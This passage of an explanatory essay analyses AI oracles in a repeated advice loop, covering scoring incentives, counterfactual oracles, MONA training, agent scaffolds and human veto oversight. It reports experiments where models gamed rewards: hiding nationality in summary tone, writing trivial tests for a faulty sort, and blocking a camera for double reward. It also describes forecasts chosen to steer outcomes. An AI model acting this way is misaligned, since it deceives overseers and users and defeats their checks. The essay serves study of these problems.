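Breaking the rule doesn't always do harm, either. If she asked the two-day question about flour, the answer on each of the first four mornings would be to use good flour today and cheap flour tomorrow. She would put off the cheap flour until the last day, when the fair has no next day for it to affect, and earn the full £920. Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, and Lattimore and Hutter note that this seldom seems to cause problems. But a simulated agent in *Generalised Discount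 Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) took a small immediate reward at every step while always planning to start on something better at the next, because it put much less weight on rewards even slightly in the future.

The baker might try to avoid this problem by telling the oracle that she will ask the same question tomorrow. But to predict what she will do tomorrow, the oracle has to consider tomorrow's window, which ends a day later, and then the window after that. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) points out that this reasoning pushes the horizon into the distant future, so the moving window effectively disappears. She might as well ask about the distant future from the start.

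A more obvious problem arises when people change the goal itself. On Monday the baker asks how to attract more customers this month, and the oracle tells her to buy a second-hand display cabinet for £300. On Tuesday her business partner, worried about the rent, asks how to raise cash by the weekend, and the oracle tells him to sell the cabinet to a dealer for £200. If they carry on like this, they lose £100 every two days, even though the oracle answers each question well.

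One person can do the same thing if she is patient on Monday and anxious on Tuesday. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) models a decision-maker who knows in advance how her patience will change and looks for a compromise between her present and future preferences. The bakers could compromise by agreeing on one question that mentions both customers and rent, and sticking to it for a month.

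### When an answer becomes part of the question

The oracle's answers can also change the goal. The baker might first ask how to judge whether her shop is doing well, and the oracle might suggest counting the customers who come back within a week. If she asks from then on how to increase that number, it becomes the goal of all her later questions, and customers who buy one very large cake a year matter little.

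Farquhar and colleagues created a small version of this situation. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that had to pass them. The researchers scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. When training rewarded the two steps together, the model learned to write correct tests that a poor program could pass, for instance by giving every test the same expected output. Its measured score went up while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Rewarding each step separately led to a lower measured score but better programs.

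That model had an incentive to set itself an easy standard because its training rewarded the result. An oracle with no such incentive can still suggest a poor measure by mistake, and the baker will pursue it just as faithfully. She can protect herself by keeping her original goal in every question. For example, instead of asking "How do I get more people to return within a week?", she can ask "How do I build a business I can live on, judging partly by how many people return?"

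### Whose goal it is

The LessWrong discussion that produced the disease example began with the question of how a tool with a goal that somebody else set differs from an agent with a goal that its programmers set. One reply was that the only difference that matters is Karnofsky's distinction between reporting a plan and carrying it out. That may be a reasonable way to classify machines, but it is less useful to someone trying to fix a loop that is going wrong.

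She can find out by changing one part at a time. If a different asker would get a different result from the same oracle, the difference comes from the asker's wording or ranking of outcomes. If two oracles make the same forecasts but give different plans in response to the same words, as they might for the patient with the daughter, part of the goal comes from how each oracle interprets those words.

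The unsold fruit cake fits neither description. The baker wants money, and the oracle correctly tells her how to get the most by tomorrow night. Any other baker who asked any accurate oracle the same two-day question would also keep the cake. Armstrong's informal test for a goal is whether many different starting points lead to the same result. By that test, the loop has the goal of never selling the cake, though nobody involved has that goal. It comes from asking the question again each morning, so a better oracle or a stronger wish for money wouldn't remove it, and the baker has to change the deadline.

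## Whether the oracle gains a reason to steer events

Changing the deadline in the question gets the baker's cake sold, but no rewording would help if the oracle had its own preference about what happened in her shop. Such a preference could arise without anyone intending it, because people act on the oracle's answers and then score those answers by what follows.

### Searching for an answer

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues against the common idea that an oracle needs no goals because it only answers questions. Telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but it depends on a highly developed brain, a watch you bought, and the skill of turning your head, which you learned as a baby. A superintelligent oracle would similarly have to choose good ways of solving problems, gather information and improve its own code. Yudkowsky concludes that this requires a powerful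 optimisation process, whatever people call it.

He is right that hard questions require a search, but the search need not involve any preference about the world. A program looking for a factor of 8,633 can try 2, 3, 5 and so on until it reaches 89, which divides it exactly. The program finds this rare number by testing only whether each division leaves a remainder, and what a reader does with the answer doesn't affect that test. An oracle has a preference about events only if something in the world beyond the answer affects which answer it selects.

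Yudkowsky's point is stronger for work that reaches outside the machine. Gathering information, for example, could mean taking over more computers, as Tallinn feared. Yudkowsky objects to giving the oracle the goal of affecting the world only through its answers, because even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects very slightly. If any effect carries an infinite penalty, every option is infinitely bad and the oracle has no basis for choosing between them. The builders would have to specify which effects matter, which is a large part of the problem they hoped to avoid.

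He also imagines a badly designed oracle that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions. An oracle would have reason to do this if developers scored it on its number of correct answers over time, but not if they scored it only on how well it answered the current question.

Scores affect an oracle through training and selection. If training ends before the café owner asks her first question, nothing that happens to her freezer can change the oracle, though it may keep tendencies from earlier training. The oracle could gain a reason to steer events if her results were used to score it in later training or to choose between oracles. Consequence-invariant training rules out both uses.

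### When only one forecast faces a test

Suppose a beekeeper has a sick hive and two treatments to choose from. Treatment A works 60% of the time and treatment B works 5% of the time. She asks the oracle for both probabilities and uses the treatment with the higher forecast. Afterwards she scores that forecast by its squared error, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better.

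If the oracle answers honestly, she uses A, and the expected error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If the oracle gives A a 0% chance and is honest about B, she uses B, and the expected error is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05², or 0.0475. The false forecast cuts the oracle's expected error by about 80%. The hive will probably die, and nobody will find out that A would have given it a better chance.

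Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that for a single event the forecast can't influence, the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. But here the forecasts also decide which event the beekeeper will observe. An honest forecast of probability p has an expected error of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. An oracle that minimises its error therefore has a reason to steer her towards actions with predictable results, whether success or failure. If a third treatment worked 99% of the time, steering her towards it would both help her and keep the oracle's expected error low.

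The same problem arises in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed as a way to get advice from many experts. The experts bet on what each action would lead to, the decision-maker picks an action, and bets on the other actions are void. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives the first a 60% chance of finishing on time and the second an 80% chance. One expert agrees about the second developer but thinks the first has a 70% chance. She can profit from knowing this only if the manager hires the first developer. So she bets as if the second were incompetent, pushes the market's forecast for the second below 70%, and collects her winnings when the manager hires the worse candidate.

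Othman and Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. They showed that if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest reporting optimal for every expert in the market. If she has only one expert, she can at least give that expert a reason to reveal which action is best.

One simple way is to give the oracle a score of 1 if the hive recovers. It would then expect 0.6 from treatment A and 0.05 from B, so it would recommend A. But this gives the oracle a stake in the hive's recovery, or in whatever the beekeeper records as a recovery. It would gain from anything that made a recorded recovery more likely, including misleading her about the state of the hive.

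### Taking a worse action on purpose

Chen and colleagues solve the honesty problem differently. The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being taken, however bad its forecast. For example, the beekeeper might use the treatment with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. After acting, she divides the score by the chance she had given the action she took.

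| Forecasts for A and B | Expected error if she always uses the better-looking treatment | Expected error with a 10% chance of the other | The same, with each error divided by the treatment's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 5% (honest) | 0.24 | 0.221 | 0.2875 |
| 0% and 5% (false for A) | 0.0475 | 0.103 | 0.6475 |

Random choice alone is not enough, as the third column shows. The false forecast still scores better because she seldom tests it. Dividing each error by the chance that she uses that treatment corrects for this. After the false forecast she uses A only a tenth of the time, but when she does, the error counts ten times as much. The expected total is then the sum of the expected errors for both treatments, whichever one she is more likely to use, so the oracle can't improve it by influencing her choice.

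Chen and colleagues also prove that every scoring rule needs the random choice. Suppose the beekeeper will never use A after a certain set of forecasts, and two experts agree about B but disagree about A. Any given report would earn both experts the same expected score, because nobody will ever check the part about A. The scoring rule therefore can't make each expert strictly prefer her own honest report.

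With honest forecasts, the remedy lowers the beekeeper's chance of saving the hive from 60% to 54.5%. If she reduces the chance of using the worse treatment to 1%, she recovers most of that loss, but the largest possible penalty rises from 10 to 100. As the chance of using the worse treatment approaches zero, the largest possible penalty grows without limit. In a market, these penalties and rewards are real money, so the decision-maker's budget determines how small a chance she can afford.

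*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something the decision-maker can observe whichever action she takes. For instance, the beekeeper could ask how A and B will perform in a neighbour's hives, if the neighbour is already testing both. Her own choice would no longer affect the scores, so she could always use the treatment with the better forecast. This works only if the neighbour's bees respond to the treatments much as hers do.

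Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a related method for choosing a research project. The asker funds both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice does. However, an oracle that could say more than a project's name might also increase its reward by harming the random one.

Random choice carries a risk in every round of the loop. If each round has a 2% chance of deliberately taking a worse action, someone who goes through 50 rounds has a 64% chance of doing so at least once. That may be acceptable when managing a beehive, but not if one of the actions could burn down a building. The user could remove dangerous actions from the list before asking. But if they rely on the oracle to identify those actions, a false warning could permanently remove a good action without anyone ever testing the warning.

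### Forecasts that come true because people read them

A forecast can also change the result directly. Suppose depositors trust an oracle completely. If it gives their bank a 95% chance of surviving the year, they leave their money where it is, and the bank does have a 95% chance. If it gives the bank a 0.1% chance, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank's chance falls to 0.1%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has a lower expected squared error, about 0.001 compared with 0.0475. Scoring the oracle by what happens after people read its forecast therefore favours the forecast that ruins the bank.

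Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask about future risks hope to prevent the harm, so they want the forecasts to prove false. An oracle scored on what happens next would score worse each time its warning prevented a disaster it had predicted.

Some questions, such as one about tomorrow's sunrise, avoid this problem because the answer can't affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke would also allow questions where the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. A forecast that a popular share will do best this week might raise its price further, but it doesn't change the ranking if the share would have come first anyway. The problem is worst when naming an unlikely result makes it likely.

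### Scoring the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is the counterfactual oracle. On a small, random share of occasions, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. An automatic checker waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. On all other occasions, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then shows people the answer. The reward is:

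R = I × S(F, o)

The oracle forecasts a quantity and is scored with a proper scoring rule. It can earn a reward only if its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected value of the quantity in a world where the answer stays hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. With the forecast hidden, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle forecast 6.

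An oracle scored on its published forecasts would do best by forecasting a profit of 10.5 for that company, because the forecast would help push the profit up to exactly that figure (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned only from erasures, when its forecasts were hidden. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Once it had learned to forecast 6, the company would earn 30% more than forecast whenever the forecast was published. Readers get a forecast that wasn't chosen to influence them, but it describes what would happen if they never saw it.

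The checker also has to be able to measure the result. To learn whether a medical treatment will work, for example, someone has to give the treatment even when an erasure hides the forecast. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's answer would then depend on how people responded to the second's. The design also fails if the oracle can tamper with the checker.

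### Erased answers in the loop

The loop normally uses every answer, but a counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when an answer is erased. Without erasures, it has no incentive to be accurate. If the system erases 1% of answers, someone who goes through 20 rounds has an 18% chance of at least one erasure. When an answer is erased, she has to choose an action without advice and wait for the result before she can ask again.

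Erasures do solve the beekeeper's earlier problem. A hidden forecast can't affect which treatment she uses, so giving A a false 0% no longer helps the oracle's score. She doesn't need to divide the errors by anything. But she must sometimes use A when the forecasts are hidden. If she always falls back on B, she never tests the forecasts for A, and the oracle has no incentive to make them accurate.

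Questions about the more distant future are harder. Suppose the café owner asks what temperature her freezer will be on Sunday if she takes the fan apart on Friday. In the normal loop, she would ask on Saturday how to put it back together. After an erasure she can't, because advice from a second oracle would affect Sunday's temperature. The counterfactual oracle therefore forecasts what would happen without further help, probably a warm freezer. It will undervalue any action that depends on later advice, so the design suits questions whose answers will be known before the next round.

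In Holtman's version, the oracle learns a model of the world and uses it to work out which answer would be the best forecast for a hypothetical world in which the person sees a blank screen. It then displays that answer in the real world. Because no answers actually have to be erased, people can use every one.

The oracle must predict how people would respond to a blank screen without ever having observed one. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people saw an answer to an unrelated question, since that gives them as little information about the current question as a blank screen would. A loop devoted to a single freezer would provide few such examples, because each answer usually bears on the next question. His version also has the same problem with later advice, because people in the imaginary world might consult another oracle when the screen is blank.

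Scoring each round separately matters too, because an oracle scored on its total accuracy would have the incentive that Bostrom's resets are meant to remove. For their oracle with few permitted answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke require the reward to depend only on the next answer, because otherwise a series of individually harmless answers could be dangerous together.

Using a new oracle for each answer doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the operators want one of 1,024 possible answers but think it safe to let an oracle choose from only 32 messages. They could get half the answer from one oracle and half from another, but the two halves could still combine into something harmful unless the operators settle the first oracle's reward before starting the second. In a loop, they would have to settle each reward before asking the next question. If the reward depends on whether a hive survives the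 winter, that allows about one round a year.

### Rating advice before anyone knows the result

An overseer could rate each piece of advice when the oracle gives it, before seeing the results. MONA, a training method, works this way. It looks only one step ahead and relies on the overseer's approval for foresight, and that approval must not depend on the action's actual results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their model, a system trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. It still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current suggestion, which is a problem for whoever can veto that suggestion.

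They compared the two methods in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash processed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers rigged the data so the correct decision always matched nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English) but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

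With ordinary training, the model scored above that limit. A second model checked the summaries for references to nationality and found almost none. The first model had learned to describe the same facts more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, and to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect it. Both models had received the same ratings for their summaries. The only difference was that ordinary training also rewarded a summary for the decision that followed.

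This is a clear case of a system learning to steer its own next step. The summary feeds into the model's next step, much as an oracle's answer feeds into the next question. Ordinary training gave the model a reason to hide a message in that summary.

The programming task, in which a model wrote tests for its own program, gave a similar result. When asked for a program to sort a list, the model with ordinary training wrote one that returned the list unchanged. It also wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers, because Gemini was already too good at such problems to show much improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a normal model would write tests that a faulty program can pass.

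The third setting was the small grid in which an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. In the released results for neural-network agents, ordinary training ended with this trick in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA training ended with the trick in 0% of cases and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train one agent that had already learned the trick, and the training removed it. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick.

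### When results leak into the rating

The protection depends on not basing approval on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a separate, fixed model and based approval on how well that model's decision turned out. The model in training once again learned to signal nationality through tone, this time to influence the fixed model's decision rather than to coordinate with its own later step.

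Someone running the loop could easily make the same mistake, because each round ends with observing what happened, and it is natural to rate the advice after seeing whether it worked. To follow MONA, the overseer would have to rate the advice before anyone carries it out, and developers would have to train on that rating alone. The next description could still include the result. If the beekeeper's hive dies, the oracle needs that information before it recommends anything else, but nobody should lower the earlier rating.

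Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market to help the overseer with the ratings. In the loan task, however, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then reward the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to score well.

Predicting whether a step will help is harder than waiting to see, and poor predictions make the system less useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do from each situation onward, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert. However, they don't recommend the method for current systems, because they expect people to be able to detect and correct those systems' tricks. MONA also removes only the incentive that training would create, so a model could still pursue long-term aims it picked up elsewhere.

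In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used a learned judge instead of a nearly perfect one to give approval in the grid. The judge combined two simple programs, one estimating the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of the camera trick. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

The poor performance may have more to do with the short training, which lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most configurations also had only one run. The absence of the trick is equally hard to interpret, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to cheat at it. Heath notes that longer training could make the agent more capable or bring the trick back.

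## What changes when a program carries out the answers

The café owner carried out the oracle's answers herself. In a language-model agent, such as a coding assistant that edits files, a program carries out the model's answers and writes nearly all the questions.

Suppose a museum manager asks such an agent to update the museum's website because closing time has moved from 5 pm to 6 pm. The program around the model (its scaffold) sends the model a prompt containing her request, a list of commands the model may name, and a record of what has happened so far, which is still empty. The model continues the text, perhaps by writing a sentence of reasoning and then naming a command that searches the site's files for "5 pm".

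The scaffold recognises the command and runs it. The search finds the phrase in the visitor page, the page footer and a press release from 2019. The scaffold adds the command and its result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. The model then writes commands that change the visitor page and the footer. It leaves the press release unchanged because the release correctly describes the old hours. After one more round to check the page, the model writes a closing message instead of a command, and the scaffold stops.

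The model produced nothing but text. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write each round as a choice of action given the record:

π(aₜ | cₜ), where cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each o is an observation, each a is an action, and π is the probability that the model outputs action aₜ given the record cₜ.

The manager worded the goal once, and the scaffold repeats her request in every prompt, so the goal is less likely to change than it was when the baker and her partner took turns asking. But the manager no longer contributes what she knows. Suppose a neighbouring museum that still closes at 5 uses the same footer. The manager might remember this if she saw the proposed edit, but she won't see it before it is made unless the scaffold pauses for her approval.

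### Text predictors in a kitchen and an online shop

In two systems from 2022, the loop worked with Google's large language model PaLM, which had not been trained on the results of its own actions.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used it to direct a kitchen robot. Their system, SayCan, had a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge". In each round it combined two numbers for every skill:

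next skill = argmax P(the skill is the right next step) × P(the skill would succeed now)

The first number came from PaLM. The prompt showed a robot explaining how it would carry out requests, and the program measured the probability PaLM assigned to each skill as the robot's next words, which is close to asking an imitation question. The second number was the answer to a forecast question, and it came from a separate network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate which skills work in which situations.

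Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. PaLM might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 50% and "find a sponge" 30%, while the other network estimates their chances of success at 5% and 90%. The program multiplies these to get 2.5% and 27%, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The program then adds that step to the prompt and asks again, until "done" gets the highest score.

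SayCan chose a correct series of skills for 84% of 101 requests in a mock kitchen, and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Most of its failures on long tasks came from stopping early, for instance after bringing one of two objects.

In ReAct, which used only text, Yao and colleagues let PaLM write "thoughts" between its actions. A thought changes nothing outside the model but becomes part of the record, so it can influence later actions. They tested this in a text game about household chores and in a simulated online shop. In the game, PaLM without thoughts sometimes lost track of earlier observations, and in one case it repeatedly tried to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

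Both groups also changed the scaffold while keeping the model the same:

| Task for PaLM | Scaffold | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for the kitchen robot | PaLM's scores only | 67% |
| | PaLM's scores and forecasts of success | 84% |
| Household game, best prompt | Actions only | 45% |
| | Actions and notes on the current state and goal | 53% |
| | Actions and free reasoning | 71% |
| Online shop | Actions only | 30.1% |
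| | Actions and free reasoning | 40.0% |

A program trained by imitation on 100,000 expert games for each type of task won only 37% of the household games. PaLM was given only a couple of worked examples in the prompt, with no such training. In the shop, expert humans succeeded 59.6% of the time.

It is less clear why the thoughts helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could spoil it. If so, PaLM was mostly continuing a familiar pattern. That weakens the case for calling it a good planner, but it was still choosing the actions that won games.

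### One line of code

Karnofsky's tool became an agent when `execute` replaced `report` in its last line, and people often say that an oracle and an agent differ by one line. One objection is that an agent has to think while it carries out a plan, not just beforehand. For example, the museum's agent couldn't have decided what to do about the press release before the search found it.

The objection works against a program that prints a complete plan and then follows it blindly, but not against the loop, which takes a few more lines:

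```
1  record = [request]
2  repeat:
3      answer = model(record)
4      if answer is a closing message: stop
5      result = execute(answer)
6      add answer and result to record
```

The one-line claim is nearly right in that the program is still very short, and most programmers could write a crude version in an afternoon.

The program is misleading about where the difficulty lies. Line 5 can require a great deal of work. When Ahn and colleagues tested a robot on opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them. Line 3 is also hard for the model, which has to notice failures, give up on bad ideas and recognise when it has finished. ReAct often failed at this. In a sample of its wrong answers to factual questions, 47% involved reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions without making progress.

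The code also doesn't show how the model in line 3 was trained. The same six lines could call a text predictor or a model rewarded for finishing tasks.

### Longer tasks and different training

Agents have improved greatly since 2022. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add much longer tasks and find that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but warn that these abilities are getting harder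 to measure.

Models are still worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

Figures from everyday work are modest too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that the benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real research. He has a point about the level of ability, since tasks that a computer can mark are tidier than most work. But the benchmark scores and OpenAI's figures are both rising quickly. Both come from systems in which a program carries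 out the model's answers, so there is no longer serious doubt that this loop can produce a capable agent.

These results are much weaker evidence about an oracle with no goals of its own, because developers now also train their models by reinforcement on the outcomes of their actions. That training appears to matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check and reward answers automatically. It finds no similar speed-up on a test without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement training has not focused on, but there is too little data from that test to be confident.

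Older experiments separate the two factors better. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from wins and losses. In both stages, it looked at a position and chose a move.

In a smaller comparison, Yao and colleagues tested language models on factual questions. When they only prompted two smaller versions of PaLM, the ReAct format did worse than simpler methods. After they trained the models on 3,000 records of ReAct searches, ReAct did best. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, beat every prompting method on a model nearly eight times its size. They had kept only records that ended in a correct answer, so even this modest training selected actions by their results.

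A pure predictor in the loop gets its goal from the request and from the people whose text it has learned to continue. Training that rewards outcomes can add tendencies that nobody requested, as it did with the model that wrote tests its own faulty sorting program could pass. So a reinforcement-trained coding agent's cheating is poor evidence that an honest predictor like Bengio's would cheat in the same scaffold, and the agent's success at a long task doesn't show that the predictor could complete it. A fair test would run one current model on the same tasks before and after its reinforcement training.

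### When the questions move inside

The museum's scaffold is a program that a company can package with the model and sell as one product. The manager, or another program acting for her, then sends one request and gets one reply, while all the rounds in between are hidden. Wang (2026) works out what this changes in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*. Computer scientists call any black box that a program can query an "oracle", so Wang also uses the word for systems that act, which Bostrom would not call oracles.

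Wang starts with a plain oracle that has no memory and always draws its answer to a given question from the same distribution. An agentic oracle can pursue a goal through several internal steps, or inspect and change an environment such as a set of files, or both. To make the comparison fair, Wang gives both oracles the same ability to answer questions. The only difference is that some questions that would have passed between the caller and the plain oracle now stay inside the agentic one. The comparison is useful here because it leaves out any effect of training.

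If the caller knows the agentic oracle's full internal procedure, and that procedure relies only on the plain oracle, nothing essential changes. The caller can run the procedure itself, ask the plain oracle the same questions, and produce the same actions with the same probabilities without using more resources. This is a precise version of the claim that an oracle in a loop can do what an agent does. The condition is hard to meet because commercial agents often depend on private tools and memory that their customers can't reproduce.

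Memory is where the agentic oracle can save money. A plain oracle forgets everything, so the caller must resend the whole record each time. Wang counts the cost in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If each of n steps adds b tokens to the record, the two systems read these amounts:

Plain oracle: b + 2b + … + nb = b × n(n + 1)/2

Agentic oracle: b × n

For 100 steps of 500 tokens, the plain oracle processes about 2.5 million tokens and the agentic oracle 50,000. If rereading a stored token counts as a tenth of reading a new one, the agentic oracle's total rises to the equivalent of about 300,000, still an eighth of the plain oracle's. The proof uses an artificial task in which every correct action depends on the entire record. For a museum website, a short summary of earlier steps would probably be enough.

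The caller also sees only the request and the reply, not the searches, retries and edits in between, and generally can't estimate from the outside what they will cost. More importantly for safety, the oracle may already have changed the files by the time it replies, so a person reading the reply may be reviewing a report of actions rather than a proposal.

Some of those actions may be impossible to undo. Wang uses "goal loss" for an action after which the goal is out of reach, such as deleting the only copy of a file that the task requires. Suppose a task needs L steps in order, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, causes goal loss with probability q, and otherwise fails harmlessly so that the system can try again. The chance of finishing is

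(p / (p + q))ᴸ

With 50 steps, a 60% chance of progress and a 0.6% chance of goal loss, the chance of reaching the goal is 61%. Raising the chance of progress to 90% improves it to 72%, while halving the chance of goal loss improves it to 78%. Allowing more retries makes no difference, because harmless failures weren't limiting success. If every route to the goal includes risky steps, those steps limit the chance of success however much computing is available.

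### Why tools might lose to agents

Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that, despite these risks, people mostly won't keep carrying out the answers themselves, because agents will be more intelligent and more useful than tools.

His argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to try. A potter who knows that a glaze melts somewhere within a range of 1,000 degrees can find the melting point to within one degree in ten firings if she always fires the kiln at the middle of the remaining range. If she picks temperatures at random, she will probably need more than a thousand. Some skills are almost impossible to learn without choosing. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain hardly any successful grips, so a system that studied only that collection would have little to learn from.

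A tool can get some of this benefit through the loop. It could recommend each temperature, and the potter could fire the kiln and report back. The tool could learn from the firings without being rewarded for a good glaze, so it need not gain a stake in the result. A potter could manage ten firings by hand, but a robot arm may need many thousands of attempts, and nobody would carry those out on a tool's instructions. Much of the learning advantage therefore comes from speed.

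Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate. He notes that the agent first has to learn when acting doesn't help, and needs enough time to benefit from its experiments. Where mistakes are permanent, that learning could do serious harm. The loop also allows nearly the opposite argument, since a tool with an obedient executor can take any action an agent can, only more slowly.

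How much slower depends on the person's share of each round. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of time the person takes at the start, and k is how many times faster the machine becomes. Suppose a round takes an hour, and the person takes six minutes of it. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the round still takes about six and a half minutes, so the whole process is only about nine times faster. The person now accounts for 92% of the time, which makes replacing her far more tempting.

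People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", humans play with the help of chess programs. Branwen writes that from about 2007 players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, and that their contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. They evidently don't want to go back to carrying out every step themselves. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes.

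Agents are also not always cheaper than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment that compared what people and agents spend to speed up the training of a small language model. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Agents were the better buy only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the six models METR tested. Newer models may do better, and the human figure is very uncertain. Still, the experiment suggests that companies will hand over cheap, easily checked steps well before difficult ones.

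In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace considers the burden of overseeing a genie, which applies equally to an agent of this kind. Someone has to be available to give instructions and consent, so a shortage of people could limit how many such systems anyone can run. How much this oversight slows the system depends on how often people must consent. A daily check would add little delay, but requiring a person to understand every decision about the machine's internal resources would slow it down severely.

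She adds that even a modest cost could be too much in a competitive market, especially if the oversight mainly prevents rare disasters. If a company drops its overseers and takes on a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe as a result, it has a 90% chance of getting through ten years unharmed, and until a catastrophe happens it would look better run than a rival that kept paying people to check.

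## Whether a veto at each step prevents harm

A company that pays people to check an AI's suggestions is paying for the power to veto them. Karnofsky's case for tool AI depends on people having that power, and so does any plan to repeatedly ask an oracle which action to take next when nobody can follow its reasoning.

### The case for a veto

Suppose the treasurer of a sailing club regularly asks an oracle what to do next to improve the club's finances. If she dislikes an answer, she ignores it. The oracle may have its facts wrong or misunderstand what she wants, but its mistakes do no damage until she acts on them.

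She also finds out early when something is going wrong. If she raises the mooring fee on the oracle's advice and three members complain, she knows this before she asks for the next suggestion and can lower the fee again.

Most actions may be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents that run on Claude, the company's AI model. Claude classified the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A reviewer with little time could concentrate on those.

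Even a mediocre reviewer can stop a harmful scheme that takes many steps. Suppose a scheme needs ten steps, and each looks odd enough that the treasurer would refuse it half the time. The chance that she approves all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. This is a good reason to ask for one action at a time, because each step gives her another chance to refuse.

But the calculation assumes that every step looks odd and that she judges each one independently. A scheme of ten ordinary-looking steps would get through every time. A veto can prevent harm only if the harm is visible in the step under review, the reviewer is able and willing to refuse that step, and she has a safe way to go on after refusing.

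### Harm that a single step doesn't show

Suppose the oracle makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 10 are harmful, and only half of those look harmful. The treasurer refuses 90% of the ones that look harmful and 2% of the harmless ones.

| Type of suggestion | Number | Refused | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and looks harmful | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful but looks harmless | 5 | 0 | 5 |
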